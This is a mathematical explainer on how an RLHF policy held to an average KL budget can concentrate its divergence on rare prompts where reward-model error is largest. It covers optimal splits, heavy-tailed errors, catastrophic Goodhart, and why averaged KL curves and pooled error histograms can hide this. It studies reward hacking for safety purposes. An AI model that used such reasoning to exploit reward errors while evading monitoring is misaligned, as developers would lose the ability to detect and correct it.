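# How a policy can spend an average KL budget on the prompts where its reward is most wrong

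## What does an average KL limit hold fixed, and what does it leave free?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models to write responses that people prefer. Developers begin with a model already trained on ordinary text and demonstrations of good answers. They show people pairs of responses to the same input, record which one each person prefers, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. They then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Because the reward model learns from limited data, some of its scores are wrong, and enough training pushes the language model towards responses that score well because of those errors. Developers usually guard against this by limiting the language model's Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from its starting point, averaged over inputs. Many different patterns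 of movement have the same average, including some that put most of the movement on the inputs where the reward model is least reliable.

### Prompts, policies and errors

A prompt x is an input that the model answers. Prompts come from a distribution ρ, which training cannot change because people's questions do not depend on the model's weights. A policy π is the language model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response y to each prompt. The reference policy π0 is the model before reward training, typically the model right after demonstration training (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

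The proxy reward is the score that training maximises. It equals the true value of a response, meaning what the developers want from it, plus a proxy error e(x,y). Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, show that a policy's average proxy reward exceeds its average true value by the average of e over the policy's own responses. This average is the exploited error. Adding a constant to every score on one prompt raises every policy's average proxy reward equally, and comparisons between two responses to a prompt reveal only differences in reward, so we can shift the error on each prompt until it averages zero under the reference policy. The reference policy then has zero exploited error, and any exploited error in a trained policy comes from training.

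### KL divergence, from one token to all prompts

On a single prompt, the KL divergence of the policy from the reference is

K_x = Σ_y π(y|x) · ln( π(y|x) / π0(y|x) ).

KL divergence is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. Suppose the reference gives a plain answer 90% of the time and a flattering one 10% of the time. A policy that gives each half the time has a divergence of 0.5·ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5·ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 nats. A policy that always flatters has a divergence of ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. More generally, if the reference produces some set of responses with probability q, a policy that only gives responses from that set has a divergence of at least ln(1/q) nats.

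Best-of-n sampling gives another sense of how large a nat is. In this method, a developer draws n responses from the reference and keeps the one with the highest score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the formula ln n − (n−1)/n for the KL divergence of this method from the reference, so 2 nats corresponds to roughly the best of 19. The paper's largest run, the best of 60,000, came to about 10 nats.

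Language models write one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* that K_x, the divergence of a whole response, is the sum, over positions in the response, of the expected divergence between the two models' next-token distributions, where the text so far comes from the new policy. Small shifts therefore add up over a long response. A shift of 0.2 nats per token adds up to 200 nats over 1,000 tokens.

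The last step is to average over prompts. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, write the training problem in its standard form, which is to maximise the average proxy reward while keeping the average of K_x over prompts at or below a budget κ. Because training doesn't change the prompt distribution ρ, the average of K_x equals the KL divergence between the joint distributions of prompt and response before and after training. So κ limits how much the model's behaviour changes overall, with each prompt weighted by how often it occurs.

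In practice developers either fix a penalty on KL divergence or adjust it to meet a target. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used both methods. It subtracted from the reward β times the log-ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's. Sometimes β was constant, and sometimes a controller raised β when the divergence overshot a target and lowered β when the divergence undershot it. The targets were 6 nats for vivid description and 10 for positive sentiment. A limit κ and a penalty β are two ways to set up the same problem, and *ARES* (2025), a paper on reasoning models, converts one to the other using strong duality, the standard link in optimisation between a constraint and its penalty. Either way, developers control the average divergence over prompts.

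Lambert, in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, describes current practice as a KL penalty with a small fixed coefficient β, or no penalty at all. He lists recent recipes for tool-using agents that drop the penalty, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3. He connects the change partly to rewards that a program can verify, which he considers much less prone to exploitation than reward models. An average KL limit therefore matters most when a learned model estimates the reward.

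### What the average permits

KL divergence is never negative, a textbook fact that *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) cites from Cover and Thomas. A prompt can therefore use as little as none of its share of the budget, but it can't free up more than that share for other prompts.

A group of prompts that makes up a share p of the distribution contributes p times its average divergence to the total. The other prompts contribute at least zero, so the group's average can be at most κ/p. With κ = 2 nats and p = 1%, the group can average 200 nats per prompt. Reaching that maximum requires the policy to match the reference exactly on all other prompts, but a policy that uses 1 nat on each of them can still average 101 nats per prompt in the group. At the 10-nat target of Ziegler and colleagues, the maximum average for a 1% group is 1,000 nats.

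An average KL limit of κ also restricts how many prompts can have a large divergence. If a fraction f of prompts each had a divergence above tκ, those prompts alone would push the average above f·tκ, so f must be less than 1/t. Under a budget of 2 nats, fewer than one prompt in ten can exceed 20 nats, and fewer than one in a hundred can exceed 200. This guarantee may be enough if reward errors do equal damage on every prompt. But which prompts have the large divergences depends on where diverging raises the reward enough to justify using the budget there.

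Best-of-n sampling would need around 10⁸⁷ candidates to reach 200 nats, which is impractical. Reinforcement learning can get there because it changes the token probabilities directly, and 0.2 nats per token is enough over a long answer. The usual monitoring might not reveal this. Lambert notes that practitioners watch the KL curve during training and treat a very large value as a sign of a bug or a broken model, but a curve that averages over prompts would be at an unremarkable 2.

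### How often large errors occur

What a policy can do with its nats of KL on a prompt x depends on how the proxy error varies among the reference policy's responses to x. Both the scale and the tail of the error matter. The scale σ_x is the standard deviation of the error under the reference policy, and the tail is how quickly the probability of an error falls as the error grows.

The table compares three error distributions, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With normal errors, the probability of exceeding z falls faster than any exponential. With exponential errors, it falls by a constant factor with each additional unit. With heavy-tailed errors, it falls more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) defines an error as heavy-tailed if this probability, multiplied by exp(tz), goes to infinity as z grows, for every positive t.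 The heavy-tailed row uses Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom.

| Error distribution | Chance of an error above 10 | Chance of an error above 20 | Most exploited error at 2 nats | Most exploited error at 200 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁸⁹ | 2 | 20 |
| Exponential | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.5 | 205 |
| Heavy-tailed | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | no limit | no limit |

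The last two columns come from a formula that needs one more definition. The log-moment function of the error on prompt x is

ψ_x(λ) = ln( average of exp(λe) under the reference policy ).

The exponential gives large errors far more weight than small ones, and the positive number λ sets how much more, so ψ_x summarizes the upper tail as a function of λ. It equals λ²σ_x²/2 for normal errors, is finite only when λσ_x is below 1 for exponential errors, and is infinite at every positive λ for heavy-tailed errors.

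### The gain curve

The gain curve G_x(k) is the most exploited error that any policy can reach on prompt x with a divergence of at most k nats. It has an exact expression:

G_x(k) = the smallest value, over all λ > 0, of (k + ψ_x(λ)) / λ.

The Donsker–Varadhan formula, a standard result about KL divergence, implies that the average of any function f under a new distribution is at most the KL divergence from the old distribution plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under the old distribution. Setting f = λe and dividing by λ, as *Central Limit Theorem for Two-Time-Scale Approximate Distributionally Robust RL* (2026) does in a related problem, shows that the exploited error is at most (k + ψ_x(λ))/λ. This holds for every positive λ, including the one that makes the bound smallest. A policy reaches that smallest bound by multiplying the reference probability of each response by exp(λe)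 and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one, with the tilt strength λ set so that the divergence is k. For bounded losses on a finite space, *Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026) states the same identity under the name entropic value-at-risk, a measure of financial risk.

For a fixed λ, (k + ψ_x(λ))/λ is a straight line in k. The lowest of a family of straight lines always bends downwards, so G_x is concave: the hundredth nat on a prompt never adds more error than the first did. For normal errors the minimum falls at λ = √(2k)/σ_x and gives

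G_x(k) = σ_x√(2k).

Aouad and colleagues derive the same square root, by the same minimisation, as a ceiling on the gain in true reward when true rewards are normal. Under this square root, four times the nats give twice the error. Exponential errors grow faster with k, since each extra nat always adds more than σ_x, though that amount falls towards σ_x as k grows.

In the heavy-tailed case ψ_x is infinite for every λ, so the bound is infinite too. Kwa and colleagues prove that the average error can in fact grow without limit under a fixed KL budget. A policy can raise the probability of errors above some threshold z to about c/z, which adds at least about c to the average error, and the KL divergence this requires shrinks to zero as z grows. They also acknowledge that a model with a finite context window has finitely many possible responses, so its errors have a maximum and cannot be heavy-tailed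 in the strict sense. On a real model, the gain curve instead climbs very steeply until it nears the largest error available.

The arithmetic from here on uses one example. Suppose that errors are normal, that 99% of prompts have an error scale of 1 and the remaining 1% an error scale of 10, and that the budget κ is 2 nats. The small group might be prompts in a language or specialism that the comparison data barely covered. If the policy uses 2 nats on every prompt, it can reach an exploited error of 2 on the ordinary prompts and 20 on the error-prone ones, for an average of 2.18. If it uses the whole budget on the error-prone group, it can reach 200 on each of those prompts, for an average of 2.0 over all prompts. Dividing the budget evenly is therefore slightly better for the policy than concentrating it all on the error-prone group, and the best split lies between the two.

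### Exploited error and harm

Responses can improve even when the exploited error is large, because the gain in proxy reward is the gain in true value plus the exploited error, and both can be positive. Gao and colleagues work through the simplest case, in which true value and error are independent and normal. Selecting on the proxy then raises both, in proportion to their variances.

Suppose that, in the example, true value has standard deviation 1 on every prompt and each prompt gets 2 nats. A policy that maximises the proxy then gains 1.41 in true value and 1.41 in error on an ordinary prompt, and about 0.2 in true value and 19.9 in error on an error-prone prompt. Neither user gets a worse answer than the reference would have given, but on the error-prone prompt the answer barely improves while its score rises by about 20. The exploited error can fall short of the ceiling G_x because the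 policy is trained on the proxy reward, never on the error by itself, so part of the divergence goes towards raising true value. On ordinary prompts the exploited error is 1.41, while the gain curve allows 2.

For the true value to fall below the reference's, something more is needed, for example large errors that tend to fall on bad responses. Gao and colleagues observed a related decline. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller proxies on its labels, and optimised against the proxies. The gold score rose at first and then fell. They point out that independent normal errors cannot produce a decline, so the errors either had another shape or depended on the true value. Heavy-tailed errors can leave the true value no better than the reference's even without such dependence. Kwa and colleagues show that, when the error is heavy-tailed and the true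 value is not, some policies reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward while their true value stays close to the reference's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart.

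## How should a policy split its KL budget to exploit the most error?

In the running example, the even split reaches an average exploited error of 2.18, slightly more than a policy that uses its whole budget on the error-prone prompts. The best split reaches 2.82 by using about 100 nats on each error-prone prompt and about 1 nat on each ordinary one, so the error-prone prompts use half the budget even though they are only 1% of all prompts. The same reasoning applies to any mix of error distributions.

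### Moving nats from one prompt to another

A split assigns k_x nats to each prompt x. Among all splits that average κ nats per prompt, the best has the highest average of G_x(k_x), where G_x is the gain curve for prompt x.

Suppose the policy starts from the even split and takes 0.01 nats away from each ordinary prompt. There are 99 ordinary prompts for every error-prone one, so this frees 0.99 nats to spend on each error-prone prompt. The exploited error falls by about 0.005 on an ordinary prompt and rises by about 4.5 on an error-prone one. Averaged over all prompts, the policy loses 0.005 and gains 0.045, which is nine times as much.

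Because the gain curves are concave, each further nat moved from ordinary prompts to error-prone ones adds less exploited error on the error-prone prompts and loses more on the ordinary ones. Moving nats stops increasing the total when the two gain curves have the same slope, so that the last nat adds the same exploited error on both kinds of prompt. For normal errors, the slope of G_x at k nats is σ_x/√(2k). At the even split, the slope is 0.5 on ordinary prompts and 5 on error-prone ones. At the best split, it is 0.705 on both.

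The same argument covers any number of prompts. At the best split, the gain curves have the same slope on every prompt that receives any nats, and a prompt receives none only if its curve starts out less steep than that. In practice almost every prompt receives some nats, because the gain curve is infinitely steep at zero whenever the error varies between responses.

A prompt's frequency doesn't affect how much error the policy gains per nat of average budget. Giving one more nat to a prompt that makes up a share p of the distribution uses p nats of the average budget and adds p times the slope to the average error, so the return per nat is the slope. When error-prone prompts are rarer, the best split gives each of them more nats, because each of those nats uses less of the average budget. If the error-prone group were 0.1% of prompts instead of 1%, the best split would use about 182 nats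 on each of them instead of about 100.

### One tilt strength for every prompt

At each k, the gain curve is the minimum of (k + ψ_x(λ))/λ over λ, so its slope is 1/λ at the minimizing λ. If the slopes are equal on all prompts, so are the tilt strengths λ. The best policy therefore tilts the reference by exp(λe) with the same λ on every prompt.

The number of nats on each prompt then follows from its errors. The logarithm of the ratio between the tilted and reference probabilities of a response is λe − ψ_x(λ). The tilted policy's average error on the prompt is ψ_x'(λ), the derivative of the log-moment function. Its prompt KL is the average of the log-ratio over its own responses, so

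K_x = λψ_x'(λ) − ψ_x(λ).

For normal errors, ψ_x(λ) is λ²σ_x²/2, so the exploited error is λσ_x² and the prompt KL is λ²σ_x²/2. Both grow with the square of the error scale, so a prompt with 10 times the error scale has 100 times the KL and 100 times the exploited error.

λ must make the average of K_x equal the budget κ. With normal errors this gives λ = √(2κ/E_x σ_x²), where E_x denotes an average over prompts. In the example the average of σ_x² is 0.99 + 0.01·100 = 1.99, so λ is about 1.42.

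| Split | Nats on an ordinary prompt | Nats on an error-prone prompt | Exploited error, ordinary | Exploited error, error-prone | Average exploited error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 2 | 2 | 2 | 20 | 2.18 |
| All on the error-prone group | 0 | 200 | 0 | 200 | 2.00 |
| Best | 1.005 | 100.5 | 1.42 | 142 | 2.82 |

### Why no other policy does better

The argument from slopes finds the best split, and a short proof confirms that nothing beats it. Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TeamTR*, a paper on training teams of language models, prove the Donsker–Varadhan formula by comparing an arbitrary distribution with the tilted one. Applied to a single prompt, their comparison gives, for any policy and any positive λ,

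K_x = D_x + λ·(the policy's average error on x) − ψ_x(λ),

where D_x is the KL divergence of the policy from the tilted policy with strength λ. The identity holds because the log-ratio of the policy to the reference is the log-ratio of the policy to the tilted policy plus λe − ψ_x(λ).

Averaging over prompts and solving for the error, for a policy that uses the whole budget, gives

exploited error = (κ + E_x ψ_x(λ) − E_x D_x) / λ.

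D_x is never negative, so the exploited error of any policy within the budget is at most (κ + E_x ψ_x(λ))/λ. This holds for every positive λ, including the one that makes the right-hand side smallest. The policy that tilts every prompt by one shared λ, with an average KL of exactly κ, has D_x = 0 everywhere and so reaches the bound. The most error that any policy can exploit is therefore

the smallest value, over all λ > 0, of (κ + E_x ψ_x(λ)) / λ.

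This is the gain curve's formula with ψ_x replaced by its average over prompts. In the example the minimum is √(2·2·1.99), or 2.82.

The identity also gives the shortfall of any other split, which is the average divergence from the best policy divided by λ. For the even split in the example, the average divergence is 0.909 nats and λ is 1.418, so the shortfall is 0.64, the difference between 2.82 and 2.18.

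If the errors have a maximum, a large enough budget lets the policy give only the responses with the largest error on every prompt, and any budget beyond that adds no exploited error. If the errors are heavy-tailed on any fixed share of prompts, ψ_x is infinite on those prompts for every positive λ, so its average is infinite and the exploited error is unbounded.

### Why nobody has to plan the split

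A KL penalty usually has the same coefficient β on every prompt. A policy that maximises its average error minus β times its average KL can treat each prompt separately, because no term in that objective connects one prompt to another. The solution on each prompt is the tilt with λ = 1/β, so a constant β produces the best split automatically. In the example, a β of 0.705 produces the last row of the table. Actual training rewards the proxy and not the error alone, so the tilt follows the proxy reward and the numbers change.

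Vuong, Zhang and Ross (2018), in *Supervised Policy Update for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, derived the shared tilt for agents that control simulated robots and play Atari games. They maximised the average advantage of the agent's actions while limiting both the KL divergence averaged over states and the KL divergence in each state. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the old policy's average in the same state, so it averages zero under the old policy, like the proxy error after shifting. In the best policy, the probability of an action is its old probability times exp(advantage/λ), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. The same λ applies in every state where the per-state limit has no effect. λ is the inverse of the tilt strength used here.

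This result suits prompts better than game states, because the prompt distribution stays fixed during training and the weights are therefore exact. In a game, an agent that changes its behaviour visits different states, so Vuong and colleagues had to approximate by weighting the states by how often the old policy visited them.

Their method first computes the ideal action probabilities for each state, then trains a neural network to imitate them. The network may not match them exactly. A language model also uses the same weights on every prompt, so it may be unable to tilt its response distribution separately for each one. The figure of 2.82 is therefore an upper bound for such a model, and a trained model may fall well below it.

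Developers can also vary the KL coefficient on purpose. *ARES* sorts training questions into easy, medium and hard, sets the coefficient according to difficulty, and lowers it further in passages where the model stays uncertain about its next words. The tilt strength then differs between prompts, so the policy no longer exploits the most error possible for its average KL. Its split could still be more concentrated than the best one if the questions with low coefficients also had large reward errors.

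### Water-filling, and dividing KL among agents

Communications engineers solved a similar problem: how to divide a fixed amount of power among channels with different noise levels. The capacity of a channel with noise N and power P is proportional to ln(1 + P/N), so its slope in P is proportional to 1/(N + P). The best split gives every channel in use the same slope, which means N + P is the same for all of them. Engineers call this method water-filling because the solution resembles water poured into a vessel with an uneven floor, where the height of the floor is the noise and the depth of the water is the power. The water settles at one level, and any channel whose floor is above that level gets no power.

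Shek, Shi and Tokekar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Trust Region Policy Optimisation*, used water-filling to divide a KL budget among cooperating agents updated one at a time. The standard method, HATRPO, gives every agent the same KL limit. Their variant, HATRPO-W, divides one total budget among the agents, aiming for the last unit of KL to improve the team's reward equally through each agent that receives any. Agent i's limit is max(0, U_i/λ − 1), where U_i is the agent's estimated improvement and λ is the common slope, so an agent with U_i below λ gets nothing.

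The derivation of this formula assumes that an agent's improvement is linear in its KL. But a linear gain has the same slope everywhere, so equalising slopes would normally give the whole budget to the single best agent. The formula is exactly right for a different gain, U_i·ln(1 + k), whose slope is U_i/(1 + k). For prompts with Gaussian errors, the gain is proportional to √k, so each prompt's share of the budget grows with the square of its error scale, and every prompt gets some of the budget unless its error never varies.

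With the same total KL, HATRPO-W ended training with 22.5% more reward than HATRPO across small games and simulated robots. A simpler version, which ranks agents by improvement per nat, gained 25.2% but varied more between runs. The agents trained on the task's own reward, so these gains were real. They are evidence that an uneven split can increase reward in actual training, at least when an algorithm sets the split explicitly. If the reward is partly wrong, the same calculation directs KL towards the errors.

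Xie and colleagues also divide KL among agents, but with a different aim. Their agents are language models that take turns in one conversation, and developers update them in sequence, allowing agent i an average KL of at most δ_i. Updating one agent changes the text the others respond to. The team's guaranteed improvement is the estimated gain minus a penalty for this, proportional to the sum of √δ_i, and minus a term for estimation errors.

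When n agents share a fixed total Δ, the sum of the square roots of their shares is largest at the even split, where it equals √(nΔ). With four agents and a total of 0.04, four equal shares of 0.01 give a sum of 0.4, while giving the whole total to one agent gives 0.2. Xie and colleagues therefore suggest larger limits for the updates that bring larger gains.

An even split maximizes their penalty for the same reason that an uneven split maximizes the exploited error. Both quantities are sums of terms of the form c·√k, and for a fixed total of k, such a sum is largest when each k is proportional to c². In the penalty, every agent has the same c, so equal shares maximize it. In the exploited error, c is proportional to σ_x, which differs between prompts. If every prompt had the same error scale and normal errors, the even split would exploit the most error. The similarity is only algebraic,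 because Xie and colleagues limit the divergence of the old policy from the new one, which they can estimate from the old policy's samples, while K_x is the divergence of the new policy from the old one.

### Why a histogram of all errors overstates the danger

A developer might measure proxy error by sampling one response to each of many prompts and plotting all the errors in one histogram. This pooled histogram mixes differences in error between responses to the same prompt with differences between prompts, and leads to a different bound.

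Because the average KL over prompts is also the KL divergence between the joint distributions of prompt and response, the Donsker–Varadhan formula applies to those as well. The average of exp(λe) over all prompts and responses is E_x exp(ψ_x(λ)), so the exploited error is at most

(κ + ln E_x exp(ψ_x(λ))) / λ.

The pooled bound replaces E_x ψ_x(λ) in the exact maximum with ln E_x exp(ψ_x(λ)). By Jensen's inequality, the replacement is never smaller, so the bound is valid, but it is loose whenever ψ_x differs between prompts.

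In the running example, the pooled bound is about 8.7, roughly three times the true maximum of 2.82. Reaching 8.7 would require tilting the distribution of prompts as well as responses. The error-prone group would have to make up 31% of prompts instead of 1%, and that shift would use 0.8 of the 2 nats. No policy can change the mix of prompts, because users choose them.

Pooling errors across prompts can also make their tail look heavier than it is on any single prompt. Suppose errors are normal on every prompt, but their variance differs between prompts and follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. The pooled errors then follow a two-sided exponential distribution with variance 1. The chance of an error above 10 is about 4 in 10 million, compared with 8 × 10⁻²⁴ for normal errors with the same variance.

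For these errors, ln E_x exp(ψ_x(λ)) is −ln(1 − λ²/2), which becomes infinite at λ = √2. With κ = 2, the pooled bound reaches its minimum of about 2.66 at λ ≈ 1.09. The exact calculation depends only on the average variance, so E_x ψ_x(λ) is λ²/2 and the maximum is √(2κ), or 2.00. The policy reaches this maximum at λ = 2, where the pooled expression is infinite. The gap widens with the budget, because the true maximum grows with √κ and the pooled bound eventually grows in proportion to κ. At 10 nats, the target that Ziegler and colleagues used for positive sentiment, the true maximum is 4.5 and the pooled bound is 9.1.

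The pooled histogram can't show which figure applies. If every prompt had two-sided exponential errors with variance 1, the histogram would be identical, but ψ_x would be the same on every prompt, so the two formulas would give the same value and a policy could reach 2.66. Telling the two cases apart requires several responses to the same prompt.

### Why the same histogram can miss a dangerous prompt

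Pooling can also hide a heavy tail. Suppose errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1 on all prompts except one in 100,000, where they follow Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to the same standard deviation. A developer who samples one response to each of 10,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of seeing no response from the heavy-tailed prompts. Even if one appears, its error has about a 2 in 10,000 chance of exceeding 10. The pooled histogram looks normal, and the formula for normal errors gives a maximum average error of 2.00 at 2 nats.

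The true maximum is infinite. On the heavy-tailed prompts, a policy could give only responses with errors above about 67,000. The average error on those prompts would then be about 100,000, which adds 1 to the average over all prompts. The KL on each of these prompts would be about 35 nats, but they are so rare that they would use only 0.00035 nats of the average budget.

Real reward models are unlikely to produce errors of that size, and a maximum error limits how much the rare prompts can add to the average. If the largest possible error on those prompts were 1,000, they could add at most 0.01 to the average exploited error. But using about 23 nats on each of them would be enough to give every response an error above 900, while raising the average KL by less than 0.001. A person who sent one of these prompts would get an answer chosen almost entirely for its error.

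## How much more error does the best split exploit than an even one?

The advantage of the best split over an even one depends mostly on the tail of the proxy error, because the tail determines how quickly the gain curve flattens. With normal errors, the best split in the running example raises the average exploited error by 29% and the error on the worst 1% of prompts by a factor of seven. With exponential errors, it raises the average more than fivefold. With heavy-tailed errors, the exploited error has no upper limit under either split.

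### Normal errors

With normal errors, an even split reaches an average of √(2κ)·E[σ_x], and the best split reaches √(2κ·E[σ_x²]). The ratio between the two averages is

√(E[σ_x²]) / E[σ_x] = √(1 + CV²),

where CV is the standard deviation of σ_x across prompts divided by its mean. In the example the mean scale is 1.09 and the standard deviation of the scales is about 0.90, so CV is 0.82 and the ratio is 1.29. That is the 2.82 against 2.18 from before. The budget cancels out of the ratio, so it would be the same at 10 nats.

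Compared with an even split, the best split multiplies the error exploited on a single prompt by σ_x/√(E[σ_x²]), which is about 7.1 on an error-prone prompt and 0.71 on an ordinary one.

The average exploited error can rise very little even when the error on a few prompts rises a lot. If the error-prone group were 0.1% of prompts instead of 1%, switching from an even split to the best one would raise the average by only 4%, but it would raise the exploited error on each error-prone prompt from 20 to 191. With scales of 1 and 10, the best split's average is at most 1.74 times the even split's, and it reaches that maximum when one prompt in eleven is error-prone.

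Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves a similar square-root ceiling, σ√(2·KL), for rewards whose log-moment function is no larger than that of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The theorem uses one σ for all prompts. In the example, σ would have to be 10, because the condition fails at large λ for any smaller value. The ceiling would then be 20, about seven times what any policy can reach.

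### What the split does to true value

These figures describe a policy that maximises the error itself. Training maximises the proxy, so we should check how the best split for the proxy affects the true value of the answers. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a policy tilts the reference by exp(λ times the proxy), its gain in true value on a prompt equals the covariance, under the reference, between the true value and the tilt weight.

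Suppose again that true value is normal with standard deviation 1 on every prompt and independent of the error. The tilt weight splits into one factor for the value and one for the error, and the covariance is λ on every prompt, whatever its error scale. The best split for the proxy has λ = √(2κ/E[σ_x² + 1]), or 1.16. This split uses about 68 nats on each error-prone prompt and 1.3 on each ordinary one.

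| | Even split | Best split for the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain in proxy reward | 3.00 | 3.46 |
| Average gain in true value | 1.40 | 1.16 |
| Average exploited error | 1.60 | 2.30 |
| Gain in true value, error-prone prompt | 0.20 | 1.16 |
| Exploited error, error-prone prompt | 19.9 | 116 |

Concentrating the KL budget raises the proxy reward by 15% and lowers the average true value by 17%. People who send ordinary prompts get worse answers, because nats that would have improved them go to the error-prone prompts instead. People who send error-prone prompts get better answers than under the even split, although the score overstates the improvement by a factor of about 100. Their improvement depends heavily on the errors being independent of the responses' true value. If large errors tend to fall on bad responses, as the decline in Gao and colleagues' gold scores suggests they may,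 68 nats of selection for error could easily make those answers worse than the reference policy's.

### Exponential errors

Now let the errors have an exponential right tail, with the same scales of 10 and 1. The gain curve becomes

G_x(k) = σ_x·v, where v solves v − ln(1 + v) = k.

Each extra nat adds σ_x(1 + 1/v) to the exploited error. On an error-prone prompt this is always more than 10, however many nats the prompt has already received. On an ordinary prompt it falls to 10 when v reaches 1/9, after 0.006 nats, so the best split never gives an ordinary prompt more than that, whatever the budget.

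With κ = 2, the best split gives each error-prone prompt about 199 nats, and these prompts together use 99.7% of the budget. The average exploited error is 20.6, compared with 3.8 for the even split. The best split exploits an error of 2,048 on an error-prone prompt, where the even split exploits 35, and 0.11 on an ordinary prompt, where the even split exploits 3.5.

As the budget grows, the ratio between the averages approaches the largest scale divided by the mean scale, which is 9.2 in the example. It is 5.4 at 2 nats, 7.3 at 10 nats and 8.8 at 100 nats. The ratio stays high when the error-prone group is rarer. If the group makes up 0.1% of prompts, the ratio at 2 nats is 5.7, whereas with normal errors it fell to 1.04. This is because the policy can spend the whole budget on a rare group without the error gained per nat falling toward zero.

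By Monteiro Paes and colleagues' main theorem, the most a policy can gain on a prompt with penalty coefficient β is exactly β times the sum of two KL divergences, the policy's from the reference and the reference's from the policy, for any reward distribution. With normal errors, the two divergences are equal and the gain is σ_x√(2K_x). With exponential errors they differ, so the square-root formula fails. On an error-prone prompt, the policy's divergence from the reference is 199 nats and the reverse divergence is only about 4, so the gain is close to β times K_x, with β just above 10. Mroueh's upper bound for tails of this kind adds a term proportional to KL to the square root. At 2 nats the bound is 40 and the exact gain is 35, and at 200 nats the bound is 2,200 and the exact gain is 2,053. He points out that rewards with such tails allow larger improvements, which helps when the tail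 is in the true value but hurts when it is in the error.

Many distributions lie between these two. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, describe tails by an index θ, where the chance of exceeding z falls roughly like exp(−z^θ). Normal errors have θ = 2, exponential errors have θ = 1, and heavy tails have θ below 1. For θ above 1, the gain curve at large k is proportional to σ_x·k^(1/θ). Equalising its slopes gives a ratio of

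(E[σ_x^q])^(1/q) / E[σ_x], with q = θ/(θ − 1).

At θ = 2, q is 2 and the formula matches the one for normal errors. As θ falls towards 1, q goes to infinity and the numerator approaches the largest scale. In the example, the ratio at large budgets is 2.0 for θ = 1.5 and 4.3 for θ = 1.2, so even tails a little lighter than exponential can make the gain from concentrating the budget several times larger than it is with normal errors.

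It is hard to measure which case applies at the KL where it matters. Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimate the best achievable gain by sampling responses from the reference and reweighting them, with 10,000 samples per prompt for their main curves, and they report that the estimates converge slowly when the penalty is small. Reweighting n samples also can never give an estimated divergence above ln n, which is 9.2 nats for 10,000 samples. The 142 in the normal case depends on the assumption that the tail keeps its shape out to 100 nats, and the 2,048 depends on the same assumption out to 199. No feasible number of samples from the reference could check either assumption.

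### Heavy tails

We can compare all these tails by asking what it costs to make large errors more common. The construction of Kwa and colleagues raises the chance of an error above a threshold z to c/z, for some constant c, and so adds at least about c to the average error. The KL this requires is at most about

(c/z) · ln( 1 / P(e > z) ),

where P(e > z) is the chance of such an error under the reference. For normal errors the logarithm grows like z², so the cost rises with z and extreme errors are a bad purchase. For exponential errors it grows in proportion to z and the cost settles at a constant. For heavy-tailed errors the logarithm grows more slowly than z, so the cost goes to zero.

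Kwa and colleagues state this in their Theorem 1 for any heavy-tailed reference distribution with a finite mean. They scale up the distribution above z by one factor and scale down the rest by another. The table applies this to Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom and standard deviation 1, with the probability above z chosen each time to make the average error 10.

| Threshold z | Share of responses with error above z | KL on the prompt, in nats |
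|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.7% | 0.78 |
| 1,000 | 0.67% | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | 0.067% | 0.014 |

An average error of 10 requires 50 nats of KL if the errors are normal, but 7.6 if they are exponential with the same scale. In the last row, 1,499 out of 1,500 responses are what the reference would have produced.

The result was known in risk analysis before anyone applied it to language models. *What's in a ball?* (2015), a paper on choosing which alternative models to guard against, calls KL too liberal for heavy-tailed models because even an arbitrarily small KL limit admits alternatives with infinite expected values. *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals* (2025) makes the same point about baselines with a finite mean. A risk analyst can dismiss such an alternative as implausible, but in reward training the alternative is a policy, and training searches for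 it because it scores well.

Zhang and colleagues give another construction, which resembles best-of-n sampling. A selector chooses among n scores with tail index θ below 1. It takes the highest with probability c/ln n and otherwise picks one at random. As n grows, the KL information the choice carries about the scores stays bounded, but the expected score grows at least as fast as (ln n)^(1/θ − 1). At θ = 1 the exponent is zero, so the growth disappears, which again puts the boundary at exponential tails.

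According to Theorem 2 of Kwa and colleagues, if the quantity has a light tail, a bounded KL bounds the gain, and the gain goes to zero as the KL does. Together the two theorems imply catastrophic Goodhart, because the gain in a light-tailed true value vanishes with the KL, but the gain in a heavy-tailed error can still be arbitrarily large.

This shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues expect that, under a fixed penalty, the reward and the KL would more likely both grow without limit, which may let true value improve. They are more pessimistic about a fixed KL target. In their toy model, a policy can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it exploits an error, and how extreme those errors are. Making the errors more extreme uses up some KL, which the policy has to recover by exploiting less often or giving up some quality. Once the proxy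 reward is large, giving up quality lowers the reward much less than exploiting less often does. The argument seems fair if the errors really are unbounded.

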